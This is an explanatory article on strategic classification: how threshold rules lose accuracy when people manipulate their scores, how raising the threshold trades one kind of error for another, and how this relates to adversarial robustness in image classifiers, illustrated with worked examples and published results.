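# Accuracy and robustness to manipulation in threshold classifiers

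## Thresholds, accuracy and people who respond

Many institutions sort people with a threshold. A university admits applicants whose test scores reach a set mark, and a lender approves borrowers above some credit score. An institution can choose its threshold by looking at which scores went with good outcomes in past cases and drawing the line where it makes the fewest mistakes. But people who want a favourable decision can often find out what the institution measures and change it. Researchers in strategic classification, a branch of machine learning and game theory, study how accurate a decision rule remains once people respond to it, and how to choose a rule with that response in mind.

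### Books on the admissions form

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts how well the child will do at school, so an admissions office could reasonably want to use it. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that the number counts can buy a few hundred and never open them. The number then indicates only that the parents want their child admitted.

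Evans, Kelley and colleagues (2010), in *Family scholarly culture and educational success*, analysed surveys that asked more than 70,000 people in 27 countries roughly how many books their family had when they were 14. Children from homes with many books got about three more years of schooling than children from bookless homes, after the researchers allowed for the parents' education, occupation and class. The researchers also had grounds for treating the count as a sign of a reading household, since only 2% of parents with 100 or more books in the Australian data never read. They granted that a family might own books without caring for them, perhaps after inheriting them, but thought it unlikely. It was unlikely because families had nothing to gain from owning books they didn't care for, but an admissions rule that counts books would give them a reason to do so.

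The count of books at home is flawed even when nobody has a motive to distort it. Engzell (2021), in *What Do Books in the Home Proxy For?*, compared pupils' reports with their parents' and found that low achievers accumulate fewer books and also underestimate how many there are, which inflates the link between the count and achievement. This evidence concerns pupils' reports, not the adult recollections in the 27-country study, but it helps to separate errors that occur when people do nothing to influence the measure from those that manipulation adds. Strategic classification studies the second kind, which appear only after an institution starts to use the measure.

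### The terms

An admissions office that counts books is using a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects someone based on what an institution has measured about them. The person or organisation awaiting the decision is the agent, and each measured quantity is a feature. If the rule uses a single number, that number is the score. A threshold classifier accepts every agent whose score is at or above a fixed value, the published threshold, written $t$.

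The true cut-off, $q$, is the lowest score at which an agent is qualified, meaning that the agent deserves the favourable decision. The office chooses $t$ but has to estimate $q$, which is a fact about the applicants. In the simplest case, everyone at or above $q$ is qualified and nobody below it is. Real scores seldom separate people so cleanly, and in many models a score gives only a probability of being qualified. In those models, $q$ is the score at which that probability reaches one half. Accuracy is the share of agents for whom the decision matches the qualification. Braverman and Garg (2020) point out in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* that a threshold at this $q$ gives the best accuracy when nobody manipulates.

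Manipulation means changing a feature to get a better decision without becoming more qualified. Buying books and not reading them is a clear example. Braverman and Garg give a less clear one, in which a student retakes the SAT, the American university entrance test, several times. This raises the student's score but may not improve their chance of succeeding at university. Some responses do make an agent more qualified, and those need a different analysis.

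A cost function, $c(x, x')$, gives the cost to an agent of moving from score $x$ to score $x'$, in the same units as the value of being accepted. Podimata's (2025) survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, describes two families of cost function that cover most of the literature. Under a distance cost, the agent's cost is proportional to how far the feature moves. Under a separable cost, each feature value has its own cost, and the agent's cost is that of the new value minus that of the old. If every book costs the same, both functions give the same result for a household adding books, so going from 50 books to 100 costs as much as 50 books.

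The cost function and the value of acceptance together determine the budget $B$, the furthest an agent is able or willing to shift the score. If acceptance is worth 1 and each book costs 1/50, then 50 books cost as much as acceptance is worth, so $B$ is 50.

An agent's best response is the move that gives the most benefit after costs, given the published rule. Let the school publish a threshold of 100 books. A household with 120 books gains nothing by buying more, and stays where it is. A household with 60 needs 40 more, at a cost of 0.8, and comes out 0.2 ahead by buying them. It buys exactly 40, because the next book would cost money and change nothing. A household with 30 books would have to spend 1.4 to gain 1, so it does not bother, and the school rejects it. In general, for an agent whose original score is $x$,

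$$\Delta_t(x) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } t - B \le x < t \\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In words: an agent who is below the threshold but within reach of it moves up to it, and everybody else stays put.

### The order of play

The decision-maker publishes a rule before seeing any individual agent's score. Each agent sees the rule and, given their original score, decides whether to change it. The agent then reports the resulting score, and the decision-maker applies the rule as published. The decision is correct if it matches the agent's original qualification.

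The decision-maker in this model usually knows what manipulation costs and what acceptance is worth to agents, but not any individual agent's features before manipulation. A form that lists 100 books looks the same whether the family has owned them all for years or bought 40 of them last week.

Economists call a game with this structure a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets in which one firm sets its output before its rival. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower observes it and responds. The commitment is essential because if the school could rewrite its rule after the forms came in, parents would have no reason to respond to the published version and would have to guess the real one. Being bound by its rule also lets the school work out, for each threshold it might publish, who would buy books and how many. It then publishes the threshold that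 gives the best decisions once parents have responded.

One could instead model the two sides as choosing at the same time. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, explain why this is fragile in spam filtering. The filter's choice is then safe only if the spammer behaves rationally, the game has just one equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone), and the spammer knows nothing about the filter beforehand. A spammer who sends test messages to see which ones get through breaks the last condition.

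At the other extreme, the Stackelberg model assumes that agents know the rule completely. Podimata considers this unrealistic, since people seldom know the whole rule an institution applies to them. The argument for the assumption is that rules are hard to keep secret. Hardt and colleagues note that rules leak, that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions, and that regulation sometimes requires disclosure. Designing for fully informed agents is therefore cautious, but a rule built for people who respond to it can misclassify people who don't.

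### Accuracy before and after the response

Write $f_t(x)$ for the decision at threshold $t$, equal to 1 (accept) when $x \ge t$ and 0 (reject) otherwise, and write $y$ for the true label, equal to 1 when the agent is qualified and 0 when not. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define two quantities with these ingredients. Non-strategic accuracy is

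$$A_0(t) = P\big(f_t(x) = y\big).$$

This is the probability that the decision on a randomly chosen agent is correct when every agent reports the original score. Strategic accuracy is

$$A_B(t) = P\big(f_t(\Delta_t(x)) = y\big).$$

This is the same probability when the decision-maker sees each agent's score after the best response. The label $y$ is the same in both formulas, because buying books does not make a child a better pupil. If $q$ is 100, accepting the household that went from 60 books to 100 counts as an error.

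The threshold appears twice in the second formula, once in the decision and once in the response. This separates the problem from ordinary machine learning, which usually assumes that new cases resemble the training data. Here the decision-maker's choice of threshold changes the new cases. If the school raises the threshold from 100 to 110, households with 50 to 59 books stop buying books and those with 100 to 109 start, so the two thresholds cannot be compared on a single set of forms. The highest accuracy that any threshold can reach once people respond is the strategic optimum, $\max_t A_B(t)$.

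Strategic accuracy does not count what qualified people spend to meet a higher threshold. Suppose the school raises its threshold to 110, and a qualified family with 100 books buys ten more to get in. The decision is correct, so strategic accuracy does not fall, but the family has paid for ten books it did not otherwise need.

### The value of acceptance, and ties

From here on, acceptance is worth 1, and an agent who falls short of the threshold by at most $B$ moves exactly to it. Published papers use the same model but sometimes differ in these details, so their numbers may not be directly comparable.

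| Source | Name for the decision-maker | Value of acceptance | Agent whose cost exactly equals that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | Jury | 2 | stays |
| Braverman and Garg | Jury | 1 | stays |
| Milli and colleagues | institution | 1 | moves |

The 2 comes from the labels. Hardt and colleagues write rejection as −1 and acceptance as 1, so an agent who moves from rejection to acceptance gains 2 and will pay anything less than that. Most other papers use 0 and 1. This changes only the scale. At 1/50 per book, the budget is 50 books if acceptance is worth 1 and 100 books if it is worth 2, and doubling the price of a book brings it back to 50. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) uses the labels −1 and 1 with an adjustable trade-off parameter, so the budget there also depends on that parameter.

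Ties between cost and gain matter when scores are whole numbers. In an example of Braverman and Garg's, scores run from 1 to 100 and each point upward costs one third, so three points cost exactly 1, which equals the gain. Their agents move only when the cost is strictly below the gain, so they go up by at most two points. Under the rule that Milli and colleagues use, the same agents would go up by as many as three. Defining $B$ as the farthest that agents will actually move accommodates both rules, with $B$ equal to 2 under the first and 3 under the second. When scores vary continuously, the tie affects only agents who are exactly $B$ short of the threshold, usually a negligible share.

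### Where the field came from

The observation behind the theory predates its mathematics. In the early 1970s central banks began to set money supply targets to control inflation, and each tended to pick whichever measure of money had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, he describes this as a throwaway line based on limited observation. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’*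 (1997) is about the auditing of British universities. Goodhart's law implies that a measure will degrade, but does not specify how far, or whether a different threshold on the same measure would still work. A model with a cost function and a budget can answer both questions.

Computer scientists came to the problem through spam. Early filters did well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up incriminating ones with punctuation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this as a game in which each change carries a penalty and the spammer makes it only if fooling the filter is worth more. In their model only malicious messages can change, and the spammer attacks a filter built without manipulation in mind, which is then adjusted in response. In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer reversed the order and had the filter commit first, as in a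 Stackelberg game. They also argued against the common worst-case assumption that one side's gain is always the other's loss, since a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters kept this order but included school applicants as well as spammers. In their model the deserving respond along with the undeserving, and both sides can benefit, as when a good college admits a good student. Their paper, a 2015 preprint published at a conference in 2016, gives an algorithm for learning a near-optimal rule from examples. Podimata credits them with introducing the problem under the name "strategic classification", and *Beyond Rational Illusion* still starts from their Stackelberg set-up a decade later.

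## One threshold with and without manipulation

This section uses Braverman and Garg's scores from 1 to 100, with a budget $B$ of two steps. An agent is qualified with a score of 50 or more. Exactly one agent has each score, which makes the counting easy. The calculations are elementary and do not come from a published paper unless the text names one.

### Three thresholds

Suppose the decision-maker publishes a threshold of 50. If nobody responds, every decision is correct. If everybody responds, the people at 48 and 49 move up to 50 and are accepted although neither is qualified, so two decisions in 100 are wrong. The person at 47 does not move, because reaching 50 would take three steps.

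Braverman and Garg point out that a threshold of 52 solves this. The person at 49 is now three steps short and no longer bothers to move. The people at 50 and 51 move up to 52, which burdens them. Accuracy is perfect again, but only because those two people move. If they never hear that the threshold allows for manipulation, or think it dishonest to adjust a score, the decision-maker rejects two qualified people.

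A threshold of 51 makes one error with or without manipulation. If nobody manipulates, it wrongly rejects the person at 50. If everybody does, the people at 49 and 50 both move up to 51, and it wrongly accepts the person from 49.

| Published threshold | Errors if nobody responds | Errors if everybody responds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | accepts 48 and 49 |
| 51 | rejects 50 | accepts 49 |
| 52 | rejects 50 and 51 | none |

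The two thresholds differ in the kind of errors they produce as well as the number. A threshold of 50 can only err by accepting someone unqualified, and a threshold of 52 only by rejecting someone qualified. Accuracy weights both errors equally, though a lender might care much more about the first and an applicant about the second.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, saw the same switch in a simulation with two features instead of one score. They trained straight-line classifiers on random points from a square, labelled so that a bent line separated the classes. Training that ignored responses gave 62.9% strategic accuracy, and all the errors were unqualified points that had moved across the classifier's line. Training that allowed for responses shifted that line and raised strategic accuracy to 88.4%, and all the remaining errors were qualified points on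 the wrong side.

The same paper repeats, as a known result, that responses can only lower the accuracy of a given rule. That is true of the threshold at 50, but the threshold at 52 has an accuracy of 98% when nobody responds and 100% when everybody does. Hikri and Rosenfeld also claim that the best accuracy with responses equals the best accuracy without them, which does hold in this example. If everybody can move up by $B$, a threshold of $q + B$ lets in exactly the people whom a threshold of $q$ would let in if nobody moved. This argument requires everyone to have the same budget and the scale to have room above $q$, and some real scores fail at least one of these conditions.

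### The people within reach

The counting carries over to any set of scores. Let $F(x)$ be the share of people whose original score is below $x$, and take any threshold $t$ from $q$ up to $q + B$. The non-strategic error, which is one minus the non-strategic accuracy, is

$$E_0(t) = P(q \le x < t) = F(t) - F(q).$$

These are qualified people who fall short of the threshold and stay where they are. The strategic error is

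$$E_B(t) = P(t - B \le x < q) = F(q) - F(t - B).$$

Raising the threshold $t$ lowers one error and raises the other. Fewer unqualified people are close enough to move up to the threshold, but more qualified people are rejected.

A threshold outside this range is never better than the nearer end of the range, whether or not people manipulate. If the threshold is below $q$, the decision-maker accepts some unqualified people even if nobody manipulates, and more if everybody does. If it is above $q + B$, some qualified people can't reach it even by manipulating.

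Adding the two errors gives

$$E_0(t) + E_B(t) = F(t) - F(t - B),$$

which is the share of people with scores from $t - B$ up to $t$. They are the people who have a reason to move, and the decision on each of them is wrong in exactly one of the two situations. A qualified person in this band gets in by moving and loses out by staying. An unqualified person in it also gets in by moving, wrongly, and is correctly turned away otherwise. The choice of threshold therefore determines when these errors occur, and it affects their total only by sliding the band to where there are more people or fewer. With one person per score the band always holds two people, which is why the rows of the table each contain two errors.

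The total also depends on the budget. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and $q$ is 50, then with a budget of 5 points, the ranges from 45 to 50 and from 50 to 55 each contain 19.1% of people. With a budget of 1 point, the ranges on either side of $q$ are 1 point wide and each contain 4.0%. An institution can reduce the total by making manipulation harder, whereas moving the threshold reduces it only if fewer people score near the new threshold.

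So far, a person's score has determined whether they are qualified. Milli and colleagues prove a version of the result for scores that give only the probability that someone is qualified. As the threshold rises, strategic accuracy increases to a peak and then declines, and the peak is never below the threshold that is best without manipulation. Raising the threshold slightly shuts out the people who could only just reach it, whose scores before manipulation are about $B$ below it. This improves strategic accuracy as long as those people are more likely to be unqualified than qualified, which is the case until the threshold reaches $q + B$. Non-strategic accuracy falls once the threshold passes $q$, so the two accuracies conflict between $q$ and $q + B$, the same range as before.

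### When only some people respond

In most real populations some people respond and others don't. Let $s$ be the share who respond, and assume for now that it is the same at every score. The error is then a weighted average:

$$E_s(t) = (1 - s)\,E_0(t) + s\,E_B(t).$$

In the 1-to-100 example, a threshold of 50 makes $2s$ errors on average, a threshold of 52 makes $2(1-s)$, and a threshold of 51 makes one whatever $s$ is. If half the people respond, all three average one error. With any other share, either 50 or 52 makes fewer errors on average than 51.

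That tie occurs because there is one person at every score. The table below gives the errors for two other populations, both with $q = 50$ and $B = 5$. The first is the normal distribution above. In the second, half the people belong to a group centred on 40 and half to a group centred on 60, each with a standard deviation of 5, as might happen on a language test taken by beginners and native speakers.

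| Scores | Threshold | Nobody responds | Everybody responds | Half respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group, centred on 50 | 50 | 0% | 19.1% | 9.6% |
| | 52.5 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| | 55 | 19.1% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Two groups, centred on 40 and 60 | 50 | 0% | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| | 52.5 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| | 55 | 7.9% | 0% | 3.9% |

When half the people respond, the midpoint threshold of 52.5 is slightly worse than 50 or 55 for the single group and clearly better for the two groups. This is because people in the single group are most concentrated around 50. A threshold of 52.5 puts the band of people within reach between 47.5 and 52.5, across that peak, while a threshold of 50 or 55 puts the band on one side of it. With two groups, people are sparsest around 50, so the band from 47.5 to 52.5 holds the fewest people.

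Raising the threshold in small steps shows the same thing for any $s$. Write $f(x)$ for the density of people at score $x$. A small rise from $t$ adds errors among qualified people at $t$ who do not respond, in proportion to $(1-s)f(t)$. It removes errors among unqualified people at $t - B$ who do, in proportion to $s f(t-B)$. The rise is worth making if

$$s\,f(t - B) > (1 - s)\,f(t).$$

In the single group with $s$ at one half, a small rise in the threshold from $t = 50$ does more harm than good, because there are more people at 50 than at 45. Above 52.5 there are more people at $t - 5$ than at $t$, so further rises help. The error therefore goes up and then down, and the best threshold is at one end of the range. The best threshold is at one end for any normal distribution and any $s$, because the ratio of $f(t-B)$ to $f(t)$ grows as $t$ rises. In this example, that means keeping the threshold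 at 50 if fewer than half the people respond and raising it to 55 if more than half do.

With two groups, the ratio falls as the threshold $t$ rises, from 2.3 at $t = 50$ to 0.44 at $t = 55$. Raising the threshold slightly from 50 removes more errors than it adds if more than about 30% of people respond. The last small rise, to 55, does so only if more than about 70% respond. If the share who respond is between about 30% and 70%, the best threshold is between 50 and 55. Otherwise it is again at one end of the range, at 50 for smaller shares and at 55 for larger ones.

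Many cut-offs are well above the average, as at a selective university. With the same single group and $q = 70$, 4.4% of people are just below $q$, between 65 and 70, and 1.7% are just above it, between 70 and 75. Raising the threshold to 75 improves accuracy once more than 27% of people respond, because far more people are just below $q$ than just above it. For a cut-off that nearly everyone passes, more people are just above $q$ than just below it, so a larger share must respond before raising the threshold helps.

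A decision-maker who doesn't know $s$ could limit the worst outcome by choosing the threshold at which the two errors are equal. In the single group that threshold is 52.5, and the error there is 9.9% however many people respond, whereas at either end it can range from 0 to 19.1%. Compared with the best threshold for a known $s$, this choice raises the error by about a third of a percentage point if half the people respond, and by much more if nearly everyone or nearly no one does.

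### When the qualified are the ones who stay put

The assumption that qualified and unqualified people respond at the same rate is convenient but often doubtful. People with good reason to expect acceptance may not look into how the score works. In the spam model of Dalvi and colleagues, only malicious messages change.

If all the unqualified people respond and none of the qualified do, both errors occur together, and the total is the whole band, $F(t) - F(t-B)$. In the 1-to-100 example, the decision-maker then makes two errors whether the threshold is 50, 51 or 52. For the single normal group, the lowest error at any threshold is 19.1%. Raising the threshold cannot restore accuracy here, because that works only if qualified people move up to the new threshold.

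*Beyond Rational Illusion* uses the term over-defense for raising a threshold to counter manipulation that does not happen, and so rejecting people who deserve acceptance. Its experiments include a mixed population in which 20% of agents make the best response and the other 80% respond with simulated psychological biases. Across six datasets, classifiers trained on the assumption that everyone makes the best response were 3.4 to 6.5 percentage points less accurate on this mixture than on the population they were trained for. Over-defense accounts for only part of that loss, since some biased agents move further than expected and are wrongly accepted.

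In *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) trained a small neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset for predicting which borrowers will soon be in financial distress. They trained it once in the usual way and once with simulated responses included in the training, then measured each version's accuracy with and without responses.

| Training | Accuracy if nobody responds | Accuracy after responses |
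|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 73.6% | 50.0% |
| Allows for responses | 62.5% | 54.3% |

The second version of the network, which allows for responses, is 4.3 points more accurate on manipulated data and 11.1 points less accurate on unmanipulated data. When the two columns are weighted by $s$, as in the formula for a mixed population, it is more accurate overall only if more than about 72% of borrowers respond.

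With a single score and a single budget, raising the threshold recovers all the accuracy lost to people's responses. The network recovered only 4.3 of the 23.6 points it had lost. It uses many features and draws curved boundaries, so it has no single threshold to raise, and the simulated responses are approximations. Geary and colleagues add that this kind of training can harm people who would never have thought of manipulating anything. Under the changed rule, they must manipulate or risk being wrongly rejected.

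### How wide a gap is enough

The conflict between the two accuracies comes from people whose scores are close to $q$, so it disappears if there are few enough of them. Let $u$ be the highest score of any unqualified person. Since $q$ is the lowest score of any qualified person, the gap between them is $q - u$.

If nobody responds, a perfect threshold $t$ must satisfy $u < t \le q$. If everybody responds, the person at $u$ must be more than $B$ short of the threshold, so $t > u + B$, and the person at $q$ must be able to reach it, so $t \le q + B$. Both limits are $B$ higher than when nobody responds, so some threshold satisfies both conditions however small the gap between $u$ and $q$ is.

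A single threshold $t$ is perfect both with and without manipulation only if the person at $u$ cannot reach it and the person at $q$ already meets it. This means $u + B < t \le q$, which is possible only if the gap $q - u$ is larger than $B$. A threshold that meets this condition is also perfect when only some people manipulate, including when only unqualified people do.

An attacker who wants the decisions to be wrong can push qualified people's scores down, which no applicant would do. Suppose the attacker can move every score by up to $B$ in either direction. The score at $u$ must stay below the threshold after being raised, and the score at $q$ must stay at or above it after being lowered. This requires $u + B < t \le q - B$, so the gap $q - u$ must be larger than $2B$.

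| The threshold must be perfect | Thresholds that work | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| if nobody responds | $u < t \le q$ | any |
| if everybody responds | $u + B < t \le q + B$ | any |
| in both situations | $u + B < t \le q$ | more than $B$ |
| against an attacker who pushes scores the wrong way | $u + B < t \le q - B$ | more than $2B$ |

In the 1-to-100 example $u$ is 49, so the gap is 1 and only the first two rows apply. If nobody had a score of 48 or 49, the gap would be 3, and a threshold of 50 would be perfect whether or not people responded. If nobody had a score from 46 to 49, the gap would be 5, and a threshold of 48 would be perfect even against the attacker. A gap of 4 is just too small, because the attacker could move the people at 46 and 50 to 48, and no rule could then tell them apart.

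In research on image recognition, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that if examples of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and also withstands an attacker who can shift any example by up to $r$. This classifier assigns each point to the class of its nearest example, which for a single score means putting the threshold in the middle of the gap. The definition in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) requires a separation of more than $2r$, which rules out the tie at 48.

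### Applicants and attackers

The last two rows of the table separate two problems that are easy to confuse. In machine learning, an adversarial attack is a small change to an input, made to cause a wrong prediction, such as slightly altering an image's pixels so that a network mislabels it. The attacker gains from any error, whereas an applicant gains only from acceptance, which is the correct decision if the applicant is qualified. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) includes a model with the same asymmetry, in which strategic behaviour does harm only where the true label is negative.

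In the normal example with $q = 50$ and $B = 5$, a threshold of 55 makes no errors if everybody wants acceptance and responds. If only unqualified people respond, the best threshold has an error of 19.1%. An attacker who can push every score by 5 points in the wrong direction causes errors on 38.3% of people at a threshold of 50, and on 34.1% at the best thresholds, 45 and 55. Because these two thresholds have the same error against an attacker, a decision-maker who prepares only for an attacker has no reason to choose 55 over 45, even though 45 wrongly accepts 34.1% of people when everybody wants acceptance and responds.

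Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, tested this idea on images. The standard defence against attacks is adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attacker has altered to cause errors. In their version, called strategic training, the attacker is replaced by an opponent who can make changes of the same size but gains only from certain wrong labels. Their opponents gain nothing from a correct label, so the experiments have no equivalent of the qualified person whose move from 50 to 52 makes the decision correct. The closest case with a single score is the one in which only unqualified people respond.

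One dataset was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The experiments included two kinds of opponent. One wants a wrong label of the same kind, such as "cat" for a dog, and the other wants a label of the other kind, such as "truck". These are the percentages of correct labels for ResNet18, a widely used network design.

| Training | Unaltered images | Opponent wants the same kind | Opponent wants the other kind | Attacker wants any error |
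|---|---|---|---|---|
| On unaltered images | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against the same-kind opponent | 78.9 | 52.5 | – | 40.7 |
| Against the other-kind opponent | 85.1 | – | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Against the attacker | 79.8 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 13.3 points. Strategic training against the other-kind opponent lowered it by only 8.0 points, and accuracy when that opponent attacked was 6.0 points higher than with adversarial training. Against the same-kind opponent, strategic training gained only 2.9 points over adversarial training, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 0.9 points lower. Ehrenberg and colleagues found that ordinary attacks already mostly turn one animal into another or one vehicle into another, so knowing that an opponent wants this rules out little. Across two datasets, three network designs and both opponents,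 strategic training did better than adversarial training on unaltered images in 11 of 12 comparisons, with the 0.9-point loss as the exception.

The risk shows in the last column, where a network trained against the other-kind opponent got 33.4% right against an attacker who wanted any error, compared with 45.5% after adversarial training. The same can happen with a single score, as in the 1-to-100 example with nobody from 46 to 49. A threshold of 52 is perfect there if everybody responds as an applicant would, but an attacker could leave the people from 50 to 53 below it. A threshold of 48 would still classify everyone correctly.

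The loss of accuracy on unaltered images also has a different cause from the loss at a raised threshold. Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel. In the CIFAR-10 training images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the closest pair from different classes was 0.212 apart. Attacks in experiments on that dataset usually change each pixel by at most 0.031, so a gap of just over 0.062 would be enough for some classifier to label all these images correctly even under attack. Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy that networks lose to training methods that generalise poorly to new images. They concede that images of different classes might lie closer together in an unlimited supply of photographs, but think such pairs are rare.

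Better training could therefore remove much of the loss in the image experiments, but it wouldn't help the people at 50 and 51. The unqualified person at 49 is one step below the lowest qualified score, which is less than the budget of two, so no single threshold can classify everyone correctly both when people manipulate their scores and when they don't.

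## Finding the best threshold from labelled examples

The calculations above relied on knowing the true cut-off. A school usually has only records of past pupils, which show how many books each household owned before anybody had a reason to buy more, and whether the pupil did well. Hardt and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such records to set a threshold that allows for households buying books in response to it. The algorithm assumes that everybody responds and that the school knows what manipulation costs. It also needs the features as they were before manipulation, so learning from forms that people have already manipulated is a separate problem.

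### A price for every state

The algorithm works for separable costs, which depend only on the price $g$ of the agent's features before and after the move:

$$c(x, x') = \max\{0,\; g(x') - g(x)\}.$$

A household that goes from 50 books to 100 pays the same whether it buys the extra 50 all at once or stops at 75 on the way. Moving to a state with the same or a lower price is free. Hardt and colleagues allow a slightly more general form, with one price list for leaving a state and another for arriving, but the argument is the same.

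Separable costs greatly reduce the number of rules worth considering. Suppose a school publishes a rule that accepts only households with exactly 100 books or with 140 to 150. Each household can buy up to 50 books, and giving books away costs nothing under this cost function. A household with 60 books can buy 40 and a household with 200 can give away 50, so both get in. A household with 49 cannot reach 100. The school therefore accepts every household that started with at least 50 books, and a plain threshold of 100 would accept the same households.

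The same reasoning applies to any rule. Let $p$ be the lowest price of any state that the rule accepts. If acceptance is worth 1, an agent gets in when $g(x) \ge p - 1$, so the rule affects who gets in only through $p$. The rule "accept every state with a price of at least $p$" has the same lowest price, so it lets in the same people and has the same strategic accuracy. The school can therefore consider only thresholds on the price scale without losing strategic accuracy, and it has just one number to choose.

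### Six households

Let a book cost 1/50 again, so that the budget is 50 books, and let the school have records of six households.

| Books owned originally | 20 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

The household with 120 books might have inherited them.

For each household, the algorithm computes the highest threshold the household could reach, which is its count plus 50. The candidates are these six numbers and the option of accepting nobody. For each candidate, the algorithm works out which households would be accepted after responding to it, and counts the errors.

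| Candidate threshold | Households that get in, by original count | Wrong decisions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | all six | 20, 40, 120 | 3 |
| 90 | 40 and above | 40, 120 | 2 |
| 120 | 70 and above | 120 | 1 |
| 140 | 90 and above | 70, 120 | 2 |
| 170 | 120 and above | 70, 90, 120 | 3 |
| 210 | 160 | 70, 90 | 2 |
| accept nobody | none | 70, 90, 160 | 3 |

The best candidate threshold is 120 books. The households with 70 and 90 books buy 50 and 30 more to reach it, and the household with 120 gets in without buying any. A school that ignored these responses would have published a threshold of 70, which makes only one error on the original records. The households with 20 and 40 books would then have bought enough to get in, bringing the total to three errors.

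The algorithm does not need to try any other thresholds, because the number of errors changes only at the candidates. For example, every threshold above 90 and up to 120 lets in the same four households. With $m$ records there are $m + 1$ candidates, which a computer can check quickly.

The algorithm takes the highest value in each such range, so the household with 70 books has no slack. If the budget were really 45 books, that household would give up and the threshold of 120 would make two errors, while a threshold of 105 would still make one.

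### What the guarantee promises

Six records are too few to predict next year's applicants. Hardt and colleagues prove how many are enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall in accuracy that the school will tolerate and $\delta$ the chance of failure it will accept. If

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m+1)}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{8m}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{8},$$

then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the algorithm's threshold has a strategic accuracy within $\varepsilon$ of the strategic optimum. For a shortfall of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, this works out at about 395,000 records, and for 5 points at about 1.75 million. These numbers are high because the bound has to hold for every possible population, and the constants in the proof are generous.

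The guarantee holds for any pattern of labels. In ordinary machine learning, some patterns are so complex that no known fast algorithm can learn them, even from many examples. Separable costs remove this difficulty. Whatever rule the school publishes, the people who get in are always those above some point on the price scale, so the algorithm only has to estimate that point.

A rule can be close to the strategic optimum and still be inaccurate. Suppose the qualified households are the ones with an even number of books. If a school accepted only even numbers, every applicant would soon have one, since a household with an odd number can give a book away. If half of the households at every level are qualified, no rule gets more than about half of the decisions right once people respond, and the algorithm is guaranteed only to come close to that figure.

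*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a version of the VC dimension, a standard measure of how hard a set of rules is to learn. The strategic version is the largest number of agents whom the rules can sort in every possible way after the agents respond. It is 1 when all agents want acceptance equally and costs are separable, however complicated the rules are. Of any two agents, the one in the more expensive state is accepted whenever the other is, so no rule can accept only the other one. The dimension is still at most 2 if agents value acceptance differently, even if some prefer rejection.

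A school may also want to reuse its records. Hardt and colleagues imagine an admissions board that first predicts academic success and later has to recruit for the basketball team. A school that wants one set of records to give good thresholds for all such questions needs more records the more varied the questions are.

### Several features

The price of a state can depend on many features. In the linear case, each unit of feature $i$ adds $\alpha_i$ to the price, so $c(x, x') = \max\{0, \alpha \cdot (x' - x)\}$. The best rule is a threshold on the weighted sum $\alpha \cdot x$, and the algorithm uses that sum in place of the number of books.

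One drawback is that the weights come from the costs, not from how well each feature predicts success. Under a linear cost, lowering one feature offsets the cost of raising another. If a book and a music lesson cost the same, a family can drop a lesson and add a book at no extra cost. If a school gave books twice the weight of lessons, any family could keep trading lessons for books until it passed, so the school would end up accepting everyone. The same happens with any linear classifier whose weights are not proportional to the costs, as long as nothing limits the trades.

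Distance costs don't have this problem, because every move costs something. Let a linear classifier accept when $w \cdot x \ge t$, and let each agent be able to move a distance of at most $B$ in any direction. For ordinary straight-line distance, the most that the weighted sum can rise per unit of distance is $\|w\|$, the length of the vector of weights. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, prove that if this classifier is correct on everyone's original features, then the classifier

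$$w \cdot x \ge t + B\|w\|$$

is correct on everyone's manipulated features. They credit the adjustment to Ahmadi and colleagues, who proposed it in 2021, and extend it to other measures of distance, for which a different norm replaces the length.

Suppose two features have weights 3 and 4, the threshold is 100 and the budget is 2. The weight vector has length 5, so the new threshold is 100 + 2 × 5 = 110. An agent whose weighted sum is 100 moves two units straight towards the boundary, which adds 1.2 to the first feature and 1.6 to the second. The sum rises by 3.6 + 6.4 = 10, and the agent is accepted. An agent at 99 could reach only 109, so it does not move. The new threshold is the $q + B$ of the single-score case, with the budget converted into units of the weighted sum.

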